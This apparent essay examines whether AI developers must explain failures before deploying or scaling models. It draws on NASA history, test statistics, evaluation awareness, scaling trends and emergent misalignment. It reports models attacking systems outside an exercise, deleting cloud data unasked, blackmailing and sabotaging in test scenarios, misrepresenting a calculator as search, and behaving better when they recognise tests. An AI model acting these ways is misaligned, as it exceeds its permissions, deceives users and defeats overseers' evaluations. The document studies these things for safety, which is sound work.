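Engineers could close an anomaly either by explaining it or by showing that it didn't matter. That seems sensible, and a developer with hundreds of known failures in a model would have to do something similar. The danger is that people under pressure to fly can decide that almost any anomaly doesn't matter.

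The rule also depended on recognizing which anomalies mattered. Before Apollo 13 launched, technicians found that one of its oxygen tanks would not empty normally after a test. They boiled the oxygen off with the tank's heater instead and judged the tank safe to fly. The long heating had damaged the insulation on the wires inside, and in April 1970 the tank exploded on the way to the Moon, though the crew survived.

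### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of the space shuttle's two booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them. The shuttle returned safely. As the erosion recurred, engineers at NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, studied it and judged it acceptable because the damage was limited and each joint had a second ring as a backup.

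In one case, gas had burned through a third of the radius of a shuttle booster's O-ring. Tests had shown that a ring would still seal until the damage was about three times as deep, and some at NASA called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, pointed out that a safety factor describes how much more load a part can take than it was designed for. The rings were not designed to erode at all. The erosion meant that something was happening that the engineers did not understand, so they had no reason to expect the next burn to stop at a third.

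In 1985, after worse damage, NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launches. The manager responsible for the boosters then waived the constraint for each flight that followed, so it never stopped a launch.

On the evening of January 27, 1986, with a very cold night forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching *Challenger*. They suspected that the cold would make the rubber rings too stiff to seal the joints quickly, but they couldn't prove it, and damage had also occurred on a warm day. Thiokol's managers overruled them. The next morning a joint leaked, and its second ring gave no protection because it was as cold as the first. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven.

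By the evening before the Challenger launch, the engineers had compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged O-rings and seen no clear pattern. The pattern became clear when the commission investigating the accident added the flights without damage. Three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer had ring damage, compared with all four of the flights at 63°F or colder. A complete table of the flights would have shown this without a full explanation of how the joint failed, and it would have given NASA a temperature limit to use while it looked for the cause.

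The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of these decisions. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that the engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules, although many people had assumed that managers knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. Their idea of an acceptable joint had gradually changed. Each flight that returned with eroded rings made erosion seem more normal, and they compared the next, slightly worse result with the last one instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*.

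The same thing can happen to AI developers. A company that has released several models with an unexplained failure and seen no disaster can easily start to treat that record as evidence of safety. It may also judge each new model against the previous one, so that a failure rate that once looked alarming becomes the baseline. Writing down a release condition before the test results arrive gives some protection, but the shuttle's launch constraint shows that a written condition doesn't help much if the manager who wants to launch can waive it.

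### Starliner

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station on a test flight that was supposed to last about a week. As it approached the station, five of its small thrusters stopped working. The crew docked safely, and most of the thrusters later recovered. On the ground, engineers fired a similar thruster repeatedly and found that heat made a small Teflon seal swell, which could block the flow of propellant. This explanation was plausible, but NASA still couldn't predict how the thrusters would behave on the way home, and no one could inspect the ones in orbit.

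Boeing believed that Starliner could bring the crew back. NASA's experts were divided, and in August the agency decided to send the capsule home without its crew. It landed safely in New Mexico in September, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule the following March. A safe landing would have been likely even if the risk of losing the crew had been 5%, so it doesn't show that NASA was too cautious. A 5% risk would have been far too high when another spacecraft was available.

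Having that other spacecraft made the decision much easier because NASA could keep people off the risky flight and still collect data from it, although two astronauts faced a long delay. An AI developer can similarly keep an older model in service while it tests a new one where nobody depends on the results.

NASA criticized itself much more harshly in the investigation report it released in February 2026. It put the flight in its most serious category of mishap and blamed hardware failures, inadequate preflight testing, and poor leadership. It was still investigating the technical root cause. Thrusters had also failed on Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the investigations of those failures had often stopped short of the cause or accepted the problem as an unexplained anomaly. Under Apollo's rule, NASA should have delayed the crewed flight.

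### The Orion heat shield

NASA did wait with Orion, the capsule that takes astronauts to the Moon in the Artemis program. When the uncrewed Artemis I flight returned in December 2022, its heat shield had lost charred material in more than 100 places. The shield is supposed to char and wear away gradually, but pieces had broken off. The capsule itself was unharmed, and the cabin would have stayed at a comfortable temperature for a crew. NASA could have argued, as it had about the O-rings, that there was plenty of safety margin.

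NASA spent about two years investigating why Orion's heat shield cracked on Artemis I, and announced the cause in December 2024. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen again and then made its final descent. Between the two periods of strong heating, gas continued to form inside the shield but couldn't escape, because the material wasn't porous enough. The pressure cracked the outer layer. Ground tests before the flight had not revealed the problem because they heated the material faster than the real flight did. When engineers reproduced the milder heating, the material cracked in the same way. The few more porous patches on the Artemis I shield had not cracked, as expected if trapped gas was the cause.

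The heat shield for Artemis II was already attached to its capsule. NASA kept it and changed the return path to shorten the period when gas could build up. It planned to use a more porous material on later flights. Some experts were not satisfied. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had worked on heat shields, objected that NASA still could not reliably predict when and how the material would crack. In April 2026, Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon and back safely.

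In early 2023, NASA would have been guessing if it had changed the re-entry path. By 2026 it knew which part of the old path had caused the cracks, so it could fly with an imperfect heat shield and avoid the conditions that caused them. One safe return is limited evidence about the remaining risk, but NASA's decision had a much better basis than the decision to return the Comet to service.

| Case | Cause known at the time? | Containment | Decision | Result |
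|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, March 1954 | No | None, only fixes for guessed causes | Resume passenger flights | Second aircraft lost after 16 days |
| Boeing 787, April 2013 | Partly: short circuit, but not its origin | Steel enclosure with a vent to the outside | Resume flights | One cell failed in January 2014, with no damage next to the enclosure |
| Apollo 10 fuel cell, 1969 | Yes | Procedure to stop the temperature swings | Fly Apollo 11 | Crew landed on the Moon and returned |
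| *Challenger*, January 1986 | Partly: engineers suspected the cold | Second O-ring, exposed to the same cold | Launch | Seven people killed |
| Starliner, August 2024 | Partly: a plausible mechanism | Astronauts stayed on the station | Return the capsule empty | Safe landing, root cause still under investigation in 2026 |
| Orion heat shield, April 2026 | Yes, though critics doubted NASA's predictions | Return path that avoids the damaging conditions | Fly with a crew | Crew returned safely |

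## What testing can show about a failure nobody can explain

Boeing's estimate of the 787 battery's failure rate relied partly on about 14,000 similar cells, none of which had failed. AI developers often have the same kind of evidence, when a model goes through thousands of tests without showing the failure they worry about. The argument for blocking deployment or scaling assumes that testing alone can't show how rare an unexplained failure is. Whether it can depends on how rare the failure has to be and how closely the tests resemble real use.

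### How much a clean run proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of its uses, and each test is an independent draw from those uses. The chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, we look for the *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

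(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 100. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that limit |
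|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A tester needs about three million tests without a failure to show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, and a billion uses at that rate would still produce about a thousand failures. If one of the tests fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million tests in total to support the same limit.

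OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks in simulation, and an automatic monitor rated the model's behavior from 0 to 4. The monitor never gave a 4, the rating for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Under the rule, the upper limit on the rate of such actions is 3/54,218, or about 1 in 18,000, so the test can't rule out about 55 cases in a million such tasks. The monitor gave 34 tasks, or about 1 in 1,600, a 3 for behavior such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI can estimate this rate much more precisely because the behavior occurred during the test.

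### One failure in a billion hours

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Regulators wanted each critical system on a civil airliner to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

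A billion hours is about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, an engineer would need three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years, to show that a system met the requirement. Running many copies at once shortens the test, but not enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, gives the example of a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average.

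Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what someone with no prior opinion should believe after *t*₀ hours without a failure. The chance of getting through another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, but only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failing, it must already have done so for a billion. An engineer can avoid this only by starting with strong confidence in the system, and Littlewood and Strigini insisted that such confidence needs a scientific basis. A tested explanation of a failure could provide that basis. This is probably the best reason to think an explanation can provide something that more testing can't.

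Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. The common faults show up first, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the engineer has to start counting the hours without a failure again.

AI developers can test much faster than aircraft engineers can. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, their million-year test shrinks to 16 days. A developer can similarly run months of chatbot questions through many copies of a model in a few days, so three million tests are feasible. They are much less feasible for agents, because at $10 per run they would cost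 $30 million.

Even when developers can run millions of tests, they still have to judge the results. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after about 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that faster computers had made very long tests possible, and that the main doubts were now about whether the test setup and the judge of the results could be trusted. Nobody can read three million answers, so AI developers use another model as the judge. If that model catches only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 6/*n*. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, somebody has to check 300 false alarms from three million clean tests.

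### When the tests or the model change

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. A boiler test is useful because a boiler that holds at high pressure should also hold at lower pressure, but software that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one.

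Astra's behavior can depend heavily on the wording of a task. The UK AI Security Institute gave it difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A tester who used only the second set of instructions would have had about a two in three chance of seeing no such attacks in 100 runs.

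Testing three million rewordings of the same thousand questions also provides much less evidence than three million independent tests would. Attackers search for inputs that trigger the failure, and a low average failure rate doesn't protect against someone who has found one.

The rule also assumes that the system stays the same, but developers change the system prompt, tools and safeguards of a model already in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT. For a typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, though they couldn't separate changes in the system from changes in what users asked. A bound can therefore become outdated while the model is still in use, and it doesn't cover a larger successor, which is a different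 system.

### A model that suspects a test

Flight software can't recognize a test, but a language model often can. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes one. Then only the unrecognized tests count as evidence, and if it recognizes a share *a* of them, the upper limit becomes

3 / (*n* × (1 − *a*))

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from an AI policy think tank, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time when the UK AI Security Institute tested it. At that rate, three million clean tests would support a limit of only 1 in 200,000 instead of 1 in a million. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the model misses tests at random. A model may most easily recognize the dramatic scenarios that testers build for the most serious failures. If it recognizes all of those, clean results set no limit on how often those failures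 occur.

The tester usually can't tell which tests the model recognized. Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage, the model mentioned being evaluated in about half of the samples at its highest reasoning setting. In one set of 20,000 runs, Astra never falsified the data it was labeling, which would normally support an upper limit of about 1 in 6,700 on its rate of falsification. But Apollo concluded that, given Astra's awareness of being tested and the short testing period, low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

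OpenAI looked for this effect in its simulated coding tasks, where Astra had received 53% fewer level-3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model had mentioned being tested, the difference was about 57%. Those tasks therefore don't explain the improvement, but it could still be due to a model recognizing tests without saying so.

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, has a different worry about Astra's near-zero scores. In comments quoted by the news site Transformer, he says they look like "whack-a-mole", meaning that OpenAI may have removed specific behaviors without removing the drives behind them. If he is right, a zero on one test shows that the tested behavior is rare but doesn't show how common the wider failure is.

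Test awareness probably matters less for confabulation. A model that treats its invented answer as true can't correct it when it detects signs of a test, although it might answer "I don't know" more often.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A tester can learn more from each question by asking it many times, because a model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may comply on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the share of bad responses to a question its *elicitation probability*. They measure it for a few hundred questions and use the ten highest values to predict the highest value among many more questions.

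Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability (the chance of a bad answer) that only one question in *n* exceeds. Based on extreme value statistics, Jones and colleagues assume that −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose *Q*(100) is 1 in 10,000 and *Q*(1,000) is 1 in 1,000. Then −ln *Q* has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases in *n* bring it to 3.89, so the tester can predict, without having seen such a question, that the worst of 100,000 questions should get a bad answer about 2% of the time.

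Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their forecasts of the worst question, 72% were that close, and 34% of all these forecasts were too low. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger, though mostly on very small probabilities.

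This forecasting method answers the claim that testers can't see beyond their own sample. It works without an explanation of the failure, as long as the failure becomes smoothly more likely as questions get worse. A failure with a special trigger, such as a particular phrase that no test question resembles, wouldn't fit the curve. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future questions would come from the same mix as the test questions, and they checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the number of questions they had tested.

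Other methods make rare failures happen more often during testing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample answers from an unsafe model, which often gives harmful ones, and weight each answer by how likely the model under test is to produce it. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 for a given question. Ordinary sampling would take 30,000 harmless answers to rule out a rate that high. Even with better sampling, the tester still doesn't know what users will ask. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* estimates how often models use extreme amounts of computing resources and reports that the estimate varies substantially with the mix of prompts.

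### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 16, 2026) describes a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write a replacement. Automatic graders then count how many of the replacements show misbehavior. After release, the same graders check real conversations, so anyone with the data can see how accurate the forecast was.

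OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. That is accurate enough for many release decisions, but some forecasts were much further off. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search ("calculator hacking") 1.7 times per 100,000 responses. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A rule that blocked release above 10 per 100,000 would have wrongly allowed this release based on the forecast.

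The overall accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because many of the rates were similar from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues found no evidence that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same. The simulation was more useful when rates changed, and those cases are the most important for a gate to catch. It beat the no-change assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Much of the remaining error seems fixable, since the researchers attribute the largest misses mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service. They estimate that without those differences, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

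Replaying real conversations also largely avoids test awareness, at least in chat. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of standard evaluations. Test awareness is harder to avoid with agents because another model has to imitate the websites and programs they use. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

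OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including one, but a billion real conversations would include about a hundred such failures. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with tools they don't have yet.

### When a bound is enough

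Testing can put a reliable enough upper limit on how often some unexplained failures happen that nobody needs to explain them before deploying or scaling a model. Confabulation in ordinary conversation is a good candidate. It happens often enough to measure, a single error usually does limited harm, and developers can test on real questions and check the rate again after release. How low the limit must be depends on how the model is used.

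A hospital might accept one harmful fabrication per 100,000 AI-written summaries of patient records. To support a claim that a model stays within that limit, reviewers would have to check 300,000 summaries against the records and find no harmful fabrications. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of work for one person. A large developer could afford this, but might have to repeat it after every significant change to the model. If researchers could explain the failure well enough to predict which records trigger it, reviewers could concentrate on those records.

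A bound on the failure rate is not enough by itself when a single failure would be a catastrophe. If a company expects its agents to carry out a billion tasks, it would need three billion runs without such a failure to show that it should expect no more than one. A bound is also not enough for failures that attackers look for or that a model might hide during a test, because tests can greatly understate how often those failures happen. Tests for all of these failures are still worth running, since a developer that finds one has good reason to stop. But if the tests find none, the developer still needs containment, or an explanation strong enough to justify the confidence that testing can't provide.

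## Whether a failure, or its fix, can be projected to a larger model

Tests on a developer's current model describe only that model. To decide whether to train a larger one, the developer needs to know how the failure will change with size. Researchers can study this by comparing models of many sizes, even when they can't explain the failure, whereas the argument for a gate assumes that nobody can tell without an explanation. As models get larger, some failures become rarer, some become more common, and some become more common for a while and then fade.

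### Failures that shrink with size

Programmers sometimes ask a model for code that can't exist. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 270 such requests to 17 models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Some requests were impossible in principle, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others named an ordinary-sounding software package or feature that doesn't exist. The models should have pointed out the problem, but in 54% of cases they made up code instead.

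Larger models did much better on the impossible tasks but only somewhat better on the invented packages and features. The table gives the share of requests for which models wrote baseless code. The "projected" column gives a forecast that someone might have calculated for the largest group from the two smaller groups alone.

| Request | Up to 7 billion | 14–32 billion | 80 billion or more, projected | 80 billion or more, measured |
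|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | 84% | 49% | 20% | 32% |
| Invented packages and features | 88% | 71% | 50% | 61% |
| Invented JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 76% | 85% |

The projection assumes that the failure rate falls as a power of the model's size *N*:

rate = *c* × *N*^(−*k*)

The typical (geometric mean) sizes of the three groups are about 7, 26 and 228 billion parameters. For the impossible tasks, the first two groups give *k* = ln(84/49) / ln(26/7) ≈ 0.41, so the projected rate at 228 billion parameters is 49% × (228/26)^(−0.41), or about 20%. All three projections are too optimistic by 9 to 12 percentage points.

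This is a hard test of projection because the models come from many companies and years. The four smallest date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026, so better training may account for some of the improvement. Comparisons within model families give mixed results. The overall rate fell from 69% to 37% between the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, but stayed at 46% between the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The gpt-oss rate may have stayed the same because the larger version uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters at a time, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller one. Training also affects the rate. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek had a rate of 68%, nearly twice that of the Qwen model of the same size.

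Textbooks discuss famous impossibility results, while hardly any document lists packages that nobody has written, which may explain the difference between the two kinds of request. The models seem to react to signs that something is wrong with a request. They accepted a misspelled package name 14% of the time and a correctly spelled but fictional JavaScript package 94% of the time. If this explanation is right, making the model larger won't help much by itself, but software that looks up each name in the official registry should help at any size. The lookup would still miss some cases, because models sometimes write ordinary code and attach the fictional name to it.

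One large model, MiniMax-M3, did much better than the rest on invented packages and features, with a rate of 31%. But on 28 of 361 requests it used up its output allowance on reasoning and never answered. When Dasu and colleagues gave it eight times the allowance, it still didn't answer five of those requests. Only one other model, an earlier MiniMax, had this problem, so extending a trend from the rest would have predicted no such failures in MiniMax-M3.

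### Failures that grow, and trends that turn

Some failures get worse as models get larger. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) recounts that larger models were more likely to repeat popular misconceptions on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into false answers. Models trained to predict text get better with size at predicting what people write, including their mistakes.

For *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find more cases and collected 11 sets of questions on which larger models did worse. In one set, *hindsight neglect*, the model has to judge whether a person was right to take a bet. Suppose a bet has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50. On average it loses $85, so taking it was a mistake even if the person won. The prompt first gives several worked examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost. The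 rule "it was right if the person won" fits all the examples but gives the wrong answer to the question that follows.

The smallest models answered roughly at random. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy fell below chance once training reached about 10²² arithmetic operations. The usual explanation is that a model must be fairly capable to find the misleading rule, and even more capable to reject it.

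In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) repeated the contest's tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computing power as any in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four of the eleven tasks. On average, it fell and then rose again. If a developer had halted training until it could explain one of the other seven failures, it would have delayed the scaling that reduced that failure. Wei and colleagues attribute the reversal to distracting tasks that only sufficiently large models can avoid. This explains why a trend might reverse, but the developer couldn't have used it to calculate when.

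A larger model's better overall score doesn't show that a particular failure has shrunk, because recent work still finds exceptions to the general improvement. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems out of 1,485 on which models of up to 10 billion parameters beat models of 70 billion or more, by 66.1% to 41.5%. Choosing the problems because the small models won exaggerates that gap, and the title suggests that making the models answer briefly is a simple remedy. Among models that interpret images, *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found that the larger one did better in 74.8% of comparisons but worse on some tests of perception.

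Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

The total harm from a failure can grow even when the failure becomes rarer. If a new model fails half as often but people use it for ten times as many tasks, they will encounter five times as many failures.

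### Whether fixes carry over

Reusing a fix that worked on the last model is risky if the fix removed only the symptom that the test measured.

Anthropic faced this problem when its Claude 4 models committed blackmail in fictional scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. On three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these transcripts reduced it to about 1%.

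Training on cases like those tests nearly eliminated misbehavior on them but did not reduce it on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had different training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such a fix can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A company could therefore meet a release condition based on the blackmail test while losing its best warning of the wider failure.

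The researchers got better results with conversations they wrote in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. These conversations look quite unlike the tests, because Claude makes no decisions of its own in them. Yet they matched the best earlier result with 3 million tokens of training data instead of 85 million, and the resulting model did better on an older version of the audit. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered a great deal, because the misbehavior rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's principles.

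Kutasov and colleagues had a partial explanation to guide them. They concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, so when it acted as an agent it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Anthropic's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The improvement from the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. But most of these experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Anthropic has applied the methods to every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, though the researchers say they have no systematic evidence of how the methods scale.

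A similar fix failed at OpenAI. Tice and colleagues had reported that a model behaves better after training on documents about well-behaved AIs and worse after training on documents about badly behaved ones. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to repeat this in March 2026 on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training.

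On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order. In ordinary chats, both copies that had read documents mostly did at least as well as the copy that had not, and on one test the copy that had read about bad AIs did better than the one that had read about good ones. On agent tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI had no good explanation for this pattern.

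The two companies used different documents, models and later training, so their results don't contradict each other. But nobody knows which difference mattered, so a third developer can't predict which result it would get. What a model has already learned can also change the effect of a fix. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same alignment training and found that they could adopt different values, depending on which descriptions of their intended behavior they had been trained on earlier.

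Some fixes carry over to larger models without a full explanation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. The agents proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, checked its scores and tried again. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits of longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that trial and error can find a fix that works on more than one model. But public benchmarks already measure these failures well, and a fix that works on a model 4.7 times larger may not work on one that is much larger still.

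Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant didn't mention. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a selected set. For instance, it suggested that AIs should enslave humans. GPT-4o-mini showed almost none of this behavior, called emergent misalignment, after the same training, so a developer using the smaller model as a stand-in would have missed the problem.

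In a control experiment, the user asked for the insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the malicious answers did not appear. This suggested that the model had learned from what the code implied about the assistant writing it.

OpenAI later found a "misaligned persona" pattern in GPT-4o's activations, which fits that idea. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. If the training strengthens a general bad character, other kinds of bad advice should have the same effect, and OpenAI found that training on wrong answers about health or car maintenance did. A little good training should also weaken the character, and a few hundred good examples were enough to restore the model's behavior.

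In its 2025 work on reward hacking, Anthropic used a related idea to prevent the damage. It told the model during training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable in that setting, so cheating no longer implied bad character. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared.

A developer can test such an account on a small model with new kinds of data before a big training run, which it can't do with a failure rate alone. The account is still incomplete. OpenAI's documents about bad AIs didn't make its model broadly worse, perhaps because they described other AIs instead of giving the model bad answers to imitate. OpenAI would also have to find the persona pattern again in each new model before monitoring or suppressing it.

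### Forecasting without an explanation

AI developers routinely extend trends without knowing what causes them. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 says the company forecast the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. Both forecasts were close. But the report gives performance on a task called hindsight neglect as an example of something hard to predict, because earlier models had got worse with size and GPT-4 reversed the trend. McKenzie and colleagues point out that overall loss improves predictably even though performance on a particular task may not.

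Loss can sometimes predict a more specific change. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models which predict text better after pretraining can also do more without writing out their reasoning. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) A developer could use this relationship to forecast that its next model will be harder to monitor, without knowing how the model reasons silently.

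Developers can sometimes project an unexplained failure to a larger model. Projection has worked best when a developer trained a series of models in nearly the same way and measured something that changed smoothly across the series and occurred often enough to count in the small models. Confabulation on short factual questions could meet these conditions, at least if the developer tracks wrong answers and abstentions separately.

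Many of the failures that would justify a gate don't meet these conditions. A disastrous failure may be too rare to show up in tests of a small model, so the developer has no trend to extrapolate. A small model may also lack the ability that makes a failure dangerous. For example, testing a model that can't break into a computer gives little evidence of whether a more capable model would do so without permission. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was similarly quite positive about the alignment of current models but very worried about that of future ones.

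A developer can reduce the risk by increasing size in smaller steps and recording a forecast before each one. In the code benchmark, the projection for impossible tasks was already 12 points too low after a ninefold increase in size. A developer that saw a similar error in its own series of models would have little reason to trust the same curve for the next increase, and no more reason to trust an explanation whose forecast was just as wrong.

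## Whether understanding has to come first, and what waiting costs

The fourth premise of the argument for a gate is that waiting would bring an explanation or containment, and that the losses from waiting would be smaller than the harm avoided. The history of technology seems to count against this premise. People ran steam engines and took aspirin for decades before anyone could properly explain either, and they would have lost a great deal by waiting.

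### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, while accepting an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Google researcher Ali Rahimi told the audience that their field had become alchemy. He argued that researchers had methods that worked but often couldn't say why. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as saying that alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services, but the same methods were moving into areas such as health care.

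Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that working devices almost always come before the theory. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He thought theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only once it matters in practice. He added that insisting on theory had led machine learning researchers to neglect neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because nobody could guarantee that training them would work.

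Rahimi and his co-author Benjamin Recht answered their critics in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). They wanted "more effort in justification, not less invention", mainly through simple controlled experiments. They said they were not asking the field to slow down, so neither side was arguing that understanding had to come first.

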